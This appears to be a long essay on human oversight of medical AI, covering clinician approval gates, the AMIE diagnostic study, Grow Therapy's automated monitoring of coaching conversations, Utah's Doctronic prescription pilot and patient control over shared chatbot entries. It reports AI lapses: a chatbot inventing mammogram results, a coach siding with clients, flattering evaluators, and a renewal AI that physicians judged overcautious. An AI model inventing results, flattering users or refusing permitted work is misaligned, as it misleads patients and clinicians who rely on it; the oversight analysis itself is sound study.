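Several hospitals now use AI to explain test results, and they disagree about whether a clinician should approve the explanation first. At Stanford, a language model drafts the explanation, and a physician reviews it and edits it if necessary before the patient sees it (Stanford Medicine, 2025). *Clinician Perspectives on AI-Generated Drafts of Patient Test Result Explanations* describes Stanford's early 2025 pilot of the tool for laboratory, imaging and pathology results. Memorial Hermann (2026), a hospital system in Houston, uses a similar tool called Art. It reports 32% fewer follow-up messages about results when clinicians started from Art's draft, a much larger drop than Vanderbilt got from its standard texts. The comparison may overstate Art's benefit, because clinicians might have used the drafts mainly for simple results. Clinicians saved an average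 of only nine seconds per comment, so most of the benefit, if real, comes from better explanations rather than faster writing.

Austin Regional Clinic in Texas sends patients an AI summary of common blood tests within an hour, labeled as automatic, before a clinician reviews the results and decides whether to follow up, according to its *Successful pilot for quickly communicating lab results expands to ARC Far West*. The clinic's physicians approved the protocols that generate the summaries, according to its *Improved adult primary care lab summaries*, but they don't approve each summary before it goes out. In the clinic's own survey, 97% of pilot patients said the summary helped them understand their results.

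*Early experience with a patient-facing AI chatbot integrated in a patient portal* (Tai-Seale, Millen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 131 volunteers in San Diego who questioned a chatbot about their own results with no clinician in between. One patient asked how much to worry about polyps found in the colon. The volunteers gave the chatbot a mean usability score of 81 out of 100, and 77% were very or extremely likely to use it again. Apart from some initial checks, nobody logged the answers or reviewed them systematically for errors, so the study shows that patients liked the answers but not whether the answers were right. Companies and health systems have not waited for evidence of accuracy before releasing similar tools. *Oracle Health Launches EHR-Integrated AI Assistant for Plain-Language Records* (Pennic, 2026) reported in August that Oracle's portal with AI explanations was generally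 available in the United States. *Atlantic Health and K Health Embed PatientGPT into MyChart* (Pennic, 2026), published the same month, described a health system that had put a chatbot for personal guidance inside its portal.

The evidence on accuracy is better for radiology reports. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, a review of 38 studies, found that lay people rated AI-rewritten reports 87% more understandable than the originals. About one in 100 rewritten reports contained a clinically significant error, which could change the apparent diagnosis or its severity. Clinicians rated the rewritten reports highly for accuracy but were less comfortable releasing them unsupervised. In a small Colorado study described by KFF Health News, patients said in 108 of 118 responses that ChatGPT's summaries clarified the report, although a few patients ended up more confused.

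At an error rate of one in 100, a hospital that sends out 100,000 explanations a year would send out 1,000 misleading ones. But the radiologist's original report stays in the record, and the patient's doctor acts on that. A wrong explanation does the most harm when it falsely reassures a patient who then decides not to come in. When a chatbot interviews patients and works out its own diagnoses, there is no radiologist's report for the doctor to act on.

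### What the Boston study tested

Unlike g-AMIE, the chatbot AMIE gave its diagnoses directly to patients. In a study by Brodeur and colleagues, supervising physicians were ready to stop a chat if they saw a risk of harm, if the AI badly upset the patient, or if the patient asked them to. They stopped none of the 100 chats, which is compatible with a true stopping rate of up to about 3%. Two of the three remarks they made to patients concerned urgency. In one, the supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, and in the other, the supervisor clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. A patient who read only AMIE's answer would have missed that clarification.

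Patients saw unapproved output from AMIE, but after every chat the supervisor debriefed them on the same video call. The debrief was meant to address their worries, clear up anything confusing and correct any mistakes or invented details in its output.

To check the diagnoses, three physicians read each patient's chart eight weeks after the visit and agreed on a final diagnosis. That diagnosis was on AMIE's list of up to seven conditions for 90% of the 98 patients who attended, among the first three for 75%, and at the top for 56%. Such a list gives a doctor a useful start, but a patient at home can't tell which entry is right, and most of the conditions she reads about will be ones she doesn't have.

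Physicians who didn't know which diagnoses came from AMIE and which came from the clinicians who saw the patients found no significant difference in quality. They also rated the two sets of treatment plans as equally safe, though the clinicians' plans were more practical and cheaper. The clinicians had an advantage because they could examine the patient and read the chart in addition to AMIE's transcript. AMIE's full plans stayed in the research files, so the study didn't test what happens when patients receive them.

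Patients thought better of AI after the chat, and still did after their visit. Yet fewer than half thought AMIE would keep their information confidential or seemed honest. In interviews, clinicians said that patients arrived with clearer stories and less anxiety, the opposite of what critics of direct release would predict. However, the study didn't measure that anxiety, and the interviews covered only the ten clinicians with the most patients.

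Clinicians returned no survey for 38 of the 98 visits, and in another 16 they had no chance to read AMIE's work. That leaves 44 visits, fewer than half, in which a clinician is confirmed to have read it. This was partly because AMIE wasn't connected to the clinic's records, so research staff had to email each transcript. Of the clinicians who read it, 75% found it helpful and 57% thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did. One rated it somewhat harmful.

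The study is only a partial test of direct release. The patients knew a doctor was watching, which may have changed how they behaved, and the doctor could correct AMIE before they acted on anything. All of them had a visit booked within days, so a wrong list had little time to cause harm. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and anyone whose main complaint was about mental health. The study also had no comparison group that saw AMIE's list only after a clinician had approved it.

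The results support the narrower claim that a clinic can show patients possible diagnoses before a booked visit without many of them becoming distressed or staying away. Only two patients missed their appointments, one because she was outside Massachusetts and couldn't legally have her video visit, and the other because the symptoms had gone. Neither came to harm. The results don't show what patients would do if they got the same list with no supervisor and no appointment.

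### Chatbots connected to medical records

Many patients are already in that position. *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI* (Sayres, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites survey data showing that about a third of US adults asked an AI chatbot health questions in the past year, and that 41% of those people uploaded personal medical information. Several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, now let users connect a chatbot to their health records, so Ruth no longer has to copy out her results. *'That's what ChatGPT told me'* (Jeffries, 2026) reported in October that Mayo Clinic and Cedars-Sinai were adapting to patients who bring a chatbot's answers to their appointments.

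Access to records makes AI's answers more useful. Sayres and colleagues, who work at Google, matched 2,257 health questions with real, de-identified patient records. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash answered each question once with no record, once with a short summary of the patient's conditions and medicines, and once with full clinical notes averaging more than 10,000 words. Clinicians rated the answers to 95 of the questions for helpfulness on a scale from −1 to 1. The average rating was 0.13 without a record, 0.53 with the summary, and 0.49 with the full notes.

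The full notes also led to more mistakes about time, such as treating a medicine the patient had stopped as current. An automated check found these mistakes in 5.7% of answers with the full notes and 2.8% with the summary. But when one question asked about mammogram results that the summary didn't contain, the model invented some. A patient who reads invented normal results may not ask for the real ones. With the full notes, the model correctly said that the results were missing.

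Supporters of direct release conclude that a clinic's approval gate can't protect patients from unchecked AI advice. That alone doesn't oblige the clinic to release anything. Pharmacies still ask for prescriptions even though some customers could buy the same pills online, and patients may trust an AI's answer more when it carries their clinic's name. A better argument is that direct release lets the doctor see what the patient has read. If Ruth reads the clinic's list at night, her doctor can open the same list the next day, see that it mentions a tumour and ask whether it frightened her. If she asks another chatbot instead, the doctor may never find out what it told her.

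## The case for moving oversight from the individual clinician to the whole system

Supporters of approval think Ruth's doctor should read the AI's list before she does, and supporters of direct release disagree. Other clinicians and researchers doubt that the doctor's review protects her much. They would rather test the software thoroughly before launch, then have clinicians review a sample of its conversations and correct the software itself.

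### The doctor's position at the gate

The BMJ article *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) argues that requiring clinicians to approve AI output shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. In its example, an endocrinologist examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it to be a benign cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If she accepts the AI's assessment, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrules it, she has to document her decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing the biopsy. If the AI then turns out to be right, the patient's treatment is delayed and the endocrinologist may be liable.

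The safest choice for the doctor is therefore to order the biopsy, even if she is right about the cyst. Requiring her approval is meant to add her judgement to the software's, but here she has a reason to suppress her own. The example is hypothetical and doesn't show that the patient would do better without her. A patient who got the warning directly from the software would probably want the same biopsy.

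The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI output. Toro-Tobon and colleagues object that this assumes busy clinicians can reliably catch errors in software whose reasoning they can't inspect. Some of that software has had little outside scrutiny. Radiology tools are regulated as medical devices, but hospitals often build their own risk scores for emergency departments, and general-purpose chatbots in primary care are often unregulated too. The approving doctor may be the only independent check on those scores and chatbots.

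Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in the Lancet viewpoint *Who's really in the loop?*, call oversight by individual clinicians symbolic, because time pressure and automation bias reduce it to cursory approval. Better software may make the problem worse. A brief from the American research agency AHRQ warns of vigilance decrement, in which clinicians who rarely see an AI make a mistake look less carefully and miss the few it does make. Careful reviewers can also do harm, as when edits by g-AMIE's overseers worsened more diagnoses than they improved. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that AI alone can outperform people with access to the same AI on some complex medical reasoning tasks, but concedes that such tasks cover only part of a doctor's work.

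Review can still work under four conditions, which Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen name in a commentary in npj Digital Medicine, according to Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*. The reviewer needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. Ruth's doctor would have to know, for instance, whether the chatbot tends to underrate headaches in heavy drinkers. She would need more than a minute between patients to read the transcript, the right to overrule the software without asking a manager, and a way to order a scan that day if she thought Ruth should have one. g-AMIE's overseers had authority over the draft, but no training and few ways to intervene.

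A clinic that met all four conditions would have a good approval gate, so the commentary is an argument against gates that don't meet them. Many clinics can't afford to meet them. The legal scholar Price observes in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) that the FDA, accreditation bodies and hospitals can each do part of the governing, but that much of it falls to the clinician in the room. He warns that rushed care, which is most common in poorly funded settings, leaves little room for careful oversight, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). For now, Price would give clinicians limited, clearly defined roles and train them to fill them. In the long run, he wants regulators to evaluate medical AI as a tool that works without constant supervision. Developers would find that test harder to pass because they could no longer count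 on a doctor to catch the product's mistakes.

### How one company oversees 350,000 conversations

Grow Therapy, an American company that connects patients with more than 25,000 mental health clinicians, offers an AI coach for use between therapy sessions. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company oversaw 352,649 coaching conversations over about ten months. Clinicians design the safeguards, watch overall quality and investigate the conversations most likely to have gone wrong, but no clinician approves the coach's replies. Scult and colleagues call this "human-on-the-loop" oversight.

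They say that reading every conversation is impractical at this scale and cite research in which people struggled to watch for rare events for more than 30 minutes. The hours alone wouldn't rule it out. Reading them all would take about 29,000 hours at five minutes each. More than half of the company's clinicians have a client who uses the coach, and if they shared the work, each would spend a little over two hours on it in ten months. Approving replies before the client sees them is much less realistic, since a client who writes at two in the morning can't wait until a therapist is awake.

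Much of the clinicians' work comes before launch. Psychologists wrote the coach's instructions, which forbid it to diagnose, recommend medicines, change a treatment plan, guide someone through a trauma or handle a crisis. They also wrote test cases in which a simulated client talks to the coach over many turns. In one, the client asks for help with anxiety and only gradually reveals that he is taking more of his medicine than his doctor prescribed. A separate language model scores each test conversation, and the company compares a sample of its scores with clinicians' ratings. If a new version passes, the company gives it to some clients and keeps others on the old one to compare the two. An outside security firm also tries to make the coach break its rules.

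During a real conversation, two language models receive every message from the client simultaneously. One writes the coach's reply, and the other screens for signs of danger, including suicidal thoughts, psychosis, violence by a partner and medical emergencies. If it finds a moderate concern, the coach checks in with the client, for example by asking whether she feels safe at home. If the concern is serious, the software pauses the conversation, shows a crisis line number and alerts the client's therapist, who decides whether she can use the coach again.

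Afterwards, another automated evaluation scores every conversation for qualities such as empathy, safety and effectiveness. Psychologists and clinical social workers then read a subset. They prioritize conversations that set off a safety alert and sample low-scoring and unusually long ones at higher rates. They also read a random sample of unflagged conversations as a baseline for judging the automated scores.

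These reviewers can change the system for everyone, which a doctor approving a single message can't do. They noticed that the safety model was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis services unnecessarily, and the company adjusted the model's thresholds. They also found that the coach was siding with clients in their quarrels with other people. The engineers traced this to the coach's memory, because the more of a client's account it carried forward, the more it adopted the client's view. They cut back the memory. Scult and colleagues report that both changes worked and that the new thresholds didn't reduce detection of real danger, but they give no figures for either claim.

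The only measure of agreement Scult and colleagues give is that human reviewers confirmed low quality about four times as often in flagged conversations as in unflagged ones. That helps in deciding what to read first, but it doesn't show how many poor conversations the flags miss. If the software flagged 10% of conversations, a fourfold difference would put only about 31% of the poor ones in the flagged group. It would have to flag 20% to catch half of them. Scult and colleagues write that flagging captures a substantial proportion of the problems, but nobody can check this without knowing the share of conversations flagged. They also don't report how many clients in danger the safety model missed, which is the most important error rate.

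Scult and colleagues also found that, among conversations with low automated scores, clinicians were less likely to see a problem if the safety model had intervened. They think the intervention had often already corrected the conversation. Another possible explanation is that the evaluator gave low scores to conversations in which the client was distressed, even though the coach had done nothing wrong. The automated scores show clients sounding more hopeful by the end of 61.9% of conversations and more motivated in 64.9%, but without a comparison group they do not establish that the coach helps. Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, a fourth advises it and the fifth collaborates with it on research.

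### From every message to none

Trials of other mental health chatbots have used anything from full review to no review at all. Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, reviewed 21 studies from 11 countries and described what people did while each chatbot was in use:

| Human oversight | Chatbots | What people did |
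|---|---|---|
| Every response | Therabot, VCounselor | Clinicians supervised all of Therabot's responses and stepped in when one was inappropriate. Trained counsellors supervised VCounselor in real time. |
| Monitoring within a clinical service | Limbic Care | Staff watched for harmful responses while patients attended group therapy. |
| Flagged content | Clare, Emohaa | Moderators monitored conversations and reviewed what the software had flagged. |
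| None reported | Most of the others | Users often got advice to seek human help in a crisis. |

Therabot's clinicians had to step in 13 times to correct inappropriate medical advice or give safety guidance. The trial excluded people with suicidal thoughts, severe depression, mania or psychosis, so a chatbot open to everyone might need more correction. Clare's developers took a cheaper approach, deliberately setting its filter to flag too much and leaving people to sort out the false alarms. This reduces the risk of missing something, provided the moderators don't start ignoring the flags.

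Only two of the 21 studies formally monitored adverse events, and both found some undesirable behaviour. In addition to the 13 interventions with Therabot, there were four lapses by Woebot, recorded by its developers, including a message that endorsed being hungover after drinking. Most of the other studies had no systematic way to detect such behaviour, so the absence of reported problems is weak evidence of safety. HopeBot, a chatbot that screens for depression, answered simulated suicidal messages with generic reassurance instead of directing the user to emergency care.

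No one has tested the same chatbot under different levels of oversight to see which level leads to less harm to users. Olisaeloka and colleagues consider full review ideal for managing crises but unlikely to scale, and suggest that software could sort conversations by risk and pass the worrying ones to people. Grow Therapy does something close to this.

### Utah's staged withdrawal of review

A regulator can also start with full review and relax it as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms, and although it is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025. The patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle, and the software checks the prescription against a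 national database of what pharmacies have dispensed. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent changes in her health and whether the medicine still works. If everything fits the guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, and if not, it passes the case to a doctor.

The agreement lists 192 medicines and excludes controlled substances, new prescriptions and changes of dose. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that an AI issued the renewal and can refer it to a doctor. Doctronic's physicians reduce their checks in three phases. They check every renewal before release for the first 250 patients and after release for the next 1,000, then 5–10% of renewals each month. In the last phase, they also conduct a quarterly review of the cases that the AI passed to a doctor.

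Some accounts, including one by a founder of the company, apply the figure of 250 to each group of medicines. Under the signed agreement, it is the total number of patients, which is a much weaker test. That is little more than one patient for each of the 192 medicines, and since most people take the common ones, physicians may never see the AI renew some of the rarer ones. The agreement also requires Doctronic to measure how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no minimum rate of agreement for moving to the next phase.

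Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. Counting approval by either physician, agreement rose to 97%. The second physician saw only the cases the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate and could not catch renewals that the first physician was wrong to approve. All the physicians worked for Doctronic, the sample was small, and the state has since begun an independent review.

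The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases and passed them to physicians, who judged it too cautious in 31% of those cases. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals.

After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Where the AI and the physicians disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers found weaknesses that a user acting in bad faith might exploit. The office had no robust evidence of benefit because it had left most of those measurements to later phases.

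The pilot has moved more slowly than its terms allow. Fierce Healthcare reported that it was still in its first phase seven months into the partnership. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, listed Doctronic among the state's pilots on October 9. The agreement's 12 months ran out later that month, so the pilot needs an extension to continue, and the agreement permits only one extension of up to a year. That may leave little time for the later phases, which would test whether review can be safely reduced.

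Doctors in Utah have objected from the start. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact, and 11 of its 14 members signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused, saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. This was a fair reply about the first phase, but the pilot is meant to remove that review later.

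Public criticism also exposed a problem with the list of medicines. Clinical experts had examined the list before launch, yet it included flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. In May, after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing it. The office also proposed that the AI ask patients on blood thinners about bruising, bleeding, new painkillers and planned operations before each renewal, and send them to a doctor if they answer yes to any question. Patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone would need a recent blood test on file. Rules like these protect every later patient on the medicine, including those whose renewals no physician reads.

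Utah has since applied the same method to first prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes an app from Nolla Health that prescribes topical acne treatments. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes on its own and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians review a sample every week. The AI can choose only from treatments approved in advance. A bad choice is likely to do less harm than one involving a blood thinner, so relaxing review early is less risky.

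Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted in the same article, asks whether Nolla's software is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in Doctronic's case, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

### Rare errors and shared blind spots

Staged review catches common mistakes well but can easily miss rare ones. Suppose that Doctronic's AI made a dangerous mistake in one of every 2,000 renewals. If each of the first 1,250 patients had one renewal, the AI would have a better than even chance of reaching the third phase without making one. At 10,000 renewals a month, it would then make about five a month. Physicians who read a random 10% of renewals would have a 41% chance of seeing at least one of those five. On average, the first mistake they saw would be the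 AI's tenth, or its twentieth if they read only 5%.

If physicians read every renewal, they would see all five mistakes each month, though a tired physician might approve some of them. Supporters of system-wide oversight can reply that they don't rely on random samples alone. Reviewers also use flags to find riskier cases, and in Utah a pharmacist still handles every renewal. But flags help only if the checking software can recognise the mistake, and it may fail in the same way as the AI it checks. Language models tend to agree with people, so a model used to evaluate an AI coach may rate flattery too favourably. In one of Grow Therapy's mock conversations, the coach encourages a client to drop a friend with bipolar disorder, and the evaluator correctly marks it down for taking sides. But the company had told the evaluator to look for flattery, and it was human reviewers who noticed the pattern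 in real conversations.

When data is missing, every checker can miss the same error. Utah's memorandum notes that the dispensing database shows which medicines a patient has collected, but not that her kidneys are failing or that a hospital told her last week to stop taking one of those medicines. Unless the patient mentions it, this information won't be available to the AI, to software that checks the AI's reasoning, or to a physician who reads the same file. Doctronic's physicians judged renewals on the information that the AI had gathered, so we can learn little about this kind of error from their high rate of agreement.

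The office considered requiring access to the patient's full record or a free video visit before any renewal, but decided that this would shut out too many people. It cites an estimate that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. It recommended instead that Doctronic ask patients for access or offer the visit, and record why any patients decline. It also argued that ordinary care is often no better informed, because doctors covering for colleagues approve queues of refill requests with little individual review. That comparison is fair for a simple renewal, but the office acknowledged that a full record matters most for long-term illness, which is the pilot's main business.

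### Keeping watch after launch

Results from a period of close review apply only to the version of the software that the physicians reviewed. If Doctronic tunes its AI to approve more renewals, as Oskowitz suggested, the 91% agreement rate no longer describes the product, and physicians should check every renewal again for a while. The same applies when a company replaces the underlying language model, even if the new model scores better on average, because it may make different mistakes.

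Sampled review can also lapse without anyone noticing. If the doctors at an approval gate stop working, messages pile up and patients complain. If Grow Therapy halved the hours of its clinical reviewers, the coach would keep answering and clients would see no difference. Utah guards against this by requiring Doctronic to report each month how many renewals physicians reviewed and how often they agreed with the AI. The state can also end the agreement at any time. But the monthly reports are a condition of a temporary waiver, with a final report due within 30 days after the waiver ends. If Utah makes AI renewals permanent, it will have to decide who counts the reviews from then on.

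## Selective sharing and the case for patient control

Under sampled review, a company's clinicians read some conversations to check the software. A client could accept that and still not want her own therapist to read the same conversations, because the therapist knows her and decides on her treatment. Supporters of patient control say she should choose what her therapist sees. Clinicians also choose what patients see, usually for the patient's own good, and some of their reasons also support letting patients choose what clinicians see.

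### What clinicians keep from patients

Many developers of monitoring tools assume that clinicians will decide what to pass on to patients. Guhan, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Developer Insights into Designing AI-Based Computer Perception Tools*, interviewed 20 people who build software that analyses faces, gestures and other behaviour for signs of conditions such as autism, depression or Tourette syndrome. Many described clinicians as the primary gatekeepers of the software's recommendations, and concluded that clinicians need output they can understand and explain. One said that a clinician who has a relationship with the patient can connect the data to the patient's past and current state. Developers also wanted to spare patients needless anxiety and findings that nobody can act on. One said that data about a patient's disease "shouldn't send them down a rabbit hole of Googling."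 The interviews took place in 2023, mostly with developers working in industry, and included no patients.

Morgado (2026) notes in *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry* that the same pattern of movement can reflect different mental states depending on a person's job, income or culture. He also cites a review in which only 2% of studies of this kind of passive monitoring had tested their models on outside data. If Ruth's phone shows that she stayed at home for four days, software can't tell whether she was depressed or had flu. Ruth knows about the flu and her therapist may not, so her explanation is needed at least as much as the clinician's. Three cancer patients who wore sensors for a week in *Development of an eHealth System* (Lucas, Bass and colleagues, 2018) liked having their clinicians monitor them but wanted to add context to the data.

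Feedback from monitoring can also upset people. *The user experience of ambulatory assessment and mood monitoring in depression* (Astill Wright, Majid and colleagues, 2025) combined 14 interview-based studies with 457 participants. One participant would fill in a questionnaire in a fairly good mood, only to find that the result indicated a much worse one. The participant began to doubt their own judgement, which made them feel worse. Hiding the score would have prevented this, but a conversation about what it meant might have too, and many participants wanted a person to explain their results.

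Clinics may also collect data that nobody can act on. The cancer clinicians in the 2018 study thought that patients would find location tracking invasive and that it might not give the clinic useful information. If they were right, the clinic has a better reason not to collect the data than to collect it and keep it from the patient.

Therapists make similar choices about what to show clients. In *Exploring Customizable Interactive Tools for Therapeutic Homework Support in Mental Health Counseling*, Wang, Escamilla and colleagues (2026) gave 14 therapists a dashboard called TheraTrack, which combines clients' homework, questionnaires and sleep data with AI summaries. The therapists wanted as much detail as possible when preparing for a session but would show clients only a few charts. One didn't want clients reading the AI summaries but would show them a chart of sleep against mood, especially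 "if I am trying to make a point." Another wondered how clients would react to the dashboard and whether it could harm them.

Choosing a helpful chart is a normal part of explaining something. But a client who sees only the chart that supports her therapist's point can't notice evidence against it, such as two weeks when she slept badly and felt fine.

### Therapeutic privilege and paternalism

Courts have dealt with this kind of withholding for decades. Under a doctrine called therapeutic privilege, a doctor may keep information from a patient if telling her would do serious harm. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a US federal appeals court ruled that doctors must disclose the important risks of a treatment, except to patients who would become too ill or distraught to decide rationally if they were told. But the court said a doctor may not keep quiet just because the patient might refuse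 a treatment the doctor thinks she needs. The UK Supreme Court set a similar limit in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the case of a diabetic woman whose obstetrician hadn't warned her about a risk of vaginal delivery. The obstetrician believed that most women who were told about it would ask for a caesarean.

Both courts were guarding against paternalism, which means overriding a competent adult's choices for her own good. Their test is also useful for AI output if applied carefully. When Ruth's doctor deleted the line about a brain tumour from the chatbot's draft, he may have thought the software was wrong. Removing a bad guess is editing and needs no special privilege. If he moved her examination forward because he also wanted to rule out a tumour, the deletion is harder to defend. The real reason would probably worry Ruth, but being worried is very different from being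 unable to decide, and she needs the reason to judge whether the appointment can wait.

Therapeutic privilege can't justify a software setting that hides every mood score from every client, because nobody has considered whether seeing the scores would harm a particular client. The American rules on access to test results also require an individual judgement. A clinic that wants to withhold information more widely could ask patients beforehand. If Ruth says she wants to hear only about results she needs to act on, her doctor can respect that without being paternalistic, as long as she can change her mind.

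### The case for letting patients choose

Patients also hold things back from clinicians, and supporters of patient control want software to make that easier. They argue that people will tell a chatbot things they wouldn't tell a person. If the clinic automatically forwards every entry, the therapist can watch the patient between sessions, and the chatbot is no longer a private place to think. The patient then writes less, and the therapist learns less than she would have without automatic forwarding.

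The interviews in *Relational Mediators* support parts of this argument. The 12 clients, ten of them LGBTQ+, had all grown up in China, and the 12 therapists practised there. One client thought talking to GPT was less risky than talking to a therapist. A therapist at a university said many students didn't trust their counsellors, and both clients and therapists worried about misuse of sensitive data. The researchers recommend letting a client share an entry once, share part of it or keep it private. The interviewees had only seen pictures of such a system, so they were predicting how they would feel about it. Some clients had the opposite problem. One had to retell the whole story whenever a new therapist took over, and would presumably have welcomed an easy way to pass it on.

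Brenner, Gutwald and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy*, propose a framework, which they describe as unvalidated, for therapists whose clients use chatbots. Therapists should ask about chatbot use at the first assessment and explain that answering is voluntary. They shouldn't demand private conversation logs, and should review selected passages only with permission. The framework is harder to apply when the clinic supplies the chatbot than when the client found it herself, because the therapist may feel obliged to read whatever the clinic's software has stored.

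People with depression disagree about sharing their data with clinicians. In the studies that Astill Wright and colleagues reviewed, some participants liked being able to show a clinician what had happened in a bad week instead of trying to remember it. Others would share only with clinicians they trusted, or feared that someone would misread the data in their medical record. One had offered data to a neurologist who wasn't interested. Another wanted the therapist to see an activity log because it "stops people like me lying." Patient control can accommodate all of them, since that last participant could set the app to send everything, whereas compulsory forwarding gives no choice to people who want privacy.

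Letting patients choose what the therapist reads, however, doesn't give them control over the data. Morgado points out that an app's owner, its cloud provider, the developer of the underlying model, and outsiders such as advertisers and insurers may all have different rights and interests in mental health data. Ruth could mark an entry "private" and keep it from her therapist, the one person bound to use it for her benefit, while several companies still had copies.

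### Disclosure when a professional will read it

Experiments can test the claim that people say less when a professional is involved. *Designing Conversational Agents to Promote Self-Disclosure and Behavior Change* (Lee, 2021) describes a study that Lee published with Naomi Yamashita and Yun Huang in 2020. Over four weeks, participants talked to one of three chatbots, which differed in how much they revealed about their own supposed lives and feelings. After a period of private conversation, the chatbot introduced a mental health professional, whom the participants never met, as someone to share with.

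Participants in all three groups were as open with the chatbot after sharing with the professional as before. Lee also found that people could stay open with the professional, at least when the chatbot had talked about itself. He concluded that trust in a chatbot can carry over to a human expert. These findings count against the idea that people stop being open as soon as a professional is involved.

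The study is weaker evidence for automatic forwarding. Its groups differed in the chatbot's conversational style, not in how much control participants had over sharing. The professional was a stranger with no say in participants' treatment, whereas Ruth's therapist will see her in person next week and may remember that she said she had stopped drinking. People also tend to open up to a chatbot over time, particularly one that seems to confide in them. This could have hidden any slight increase in guardedness when the professional became involved.

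Newer work hasn't settled the matter. *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* describes two conflicting lines of research. In one, people who believed they were dealing with a computer were less afraid to disclose information and less concerned with making a good impression. The other suggests that in health care, distrust of software may outweigh this effect. In the paper's own experiment, participants imagine giving sensitive information to either a medical chatbot or a human provider. A chatbot that passes the information on to a human falls between these two cases.

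A better experiment would need to assign patients at random to automatic forwarding or patient control, then compare both what they write and what reaches their therapists. Suppose Ruth would write ten entries about her drinking if she could decide later whether to release them, but only four if her therapist received everything. Patient control would give the therapist more entries only if Ruth released at least five of the ten. Researchers should also check how the patients are doing, because Ruth may benefit from writing entries that nobody else reads.

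### One week of entries

Suppose that Ruth's headache turns out to be harmless, and she starts seeing a therapist about her separation. On Monday afternoon she tells the therapist that she has stopped drinking. Over the following week, she writes to the clinic's chatbot every evening:

- **Monday:** She argued with her husband on the phone and expects to sleep badly.
- **Tuesday:** She slept four hours but had a good walk with a neighbour.
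- **Wednesday:** She drank a bottle and a half of wine alone.
- **Thursday:** She was too ill to work and is ashamed of having lied to the therapist.
- **Friday:** She writes that everyone would manage fine without her. When the chatbot asks, she says that she has no plan to hurt herself.
- **Saturday:** She had lunch with her daughter and felt better.
- **Sunday:** She found the therapist's breathing exercises annoying.

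If the clinic forwarded everything, the therapist could read all seven entries before the next session, provided Ruth had still written them. The table shows what would happen under four other designs.

| Design | What the therapist learns by next Monday afternoon | What the therapist misses |
|---|---|---|
| Item-by-item release: Ruth sends the entries for Monday, Tuesday and Saturday | An argument and a bad night, then a better week | The drinking, the lie, Friday's remark and the trouble with the exercises |
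| Summary without transcript: software describes the week in two sentences | Loneliness and some drinking in midweek, and a better weekend with family | How much she drank, the lie and what she wrote on Friday |
| Delayed release: each entry goes out after five days unless Ruth withdraws it | The argument, the bad night and the walk | Everything from Wednesday onwards |
| Emergency override, added to any of the above | Friday's remark, possibly the same night, if it meets the threshold | Whatever else the main design holds back |

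Letting Ruth decide whether to share each entry gives her the most control, but it also gives the therapist the most misleading picture. Each entry she sent is true, but together they suggest that she is recovering, and the therapist might reasonably propose meeting less often. Ruth also has to make seven decisions in a week when she is tired and ashamed.

Software could help with those decisions. *HEALTH+* (Maiyya, Sharma and Kumar, 2025) outlines a system in which patients collect their own medical records and software recommends which ones to share with each professional. In the paper's example, Alice has a damaged spinal disc and obsessive compulsive disorder. The technician who scans her back needs the doctor's referral but not her psychiatric history, while her family doctor may need both because of the medicines involved. The software would learn from hospital data which records matter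 for which treatments. The system is still only a proposal, and relevance can be hard to predict. If Alice had an old metal implant in her ear, the record would seem unrelated to her back, but the technician would need to know about it before an MRI scan.

Sharing a summary without the transcript keeps Ruth's exact words private. *Relational Mediators* favors summaries of themes, triggers and progress over full transcripts, because summaries make it harder to identify a client and may leave her feeling less watched. In *MIND*, Zou, Xu and colleagues (2026) found similar worries among clinicians, one of whom was nervous about having any transcript in a patient's medical record. Transcripts can also become legal evidence, which matters to Ruth if her husband's lawyer might ask about Wednesday night. But the summary here tells the therapist more than Ruth's own selection did, because it mentions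 the drinking.

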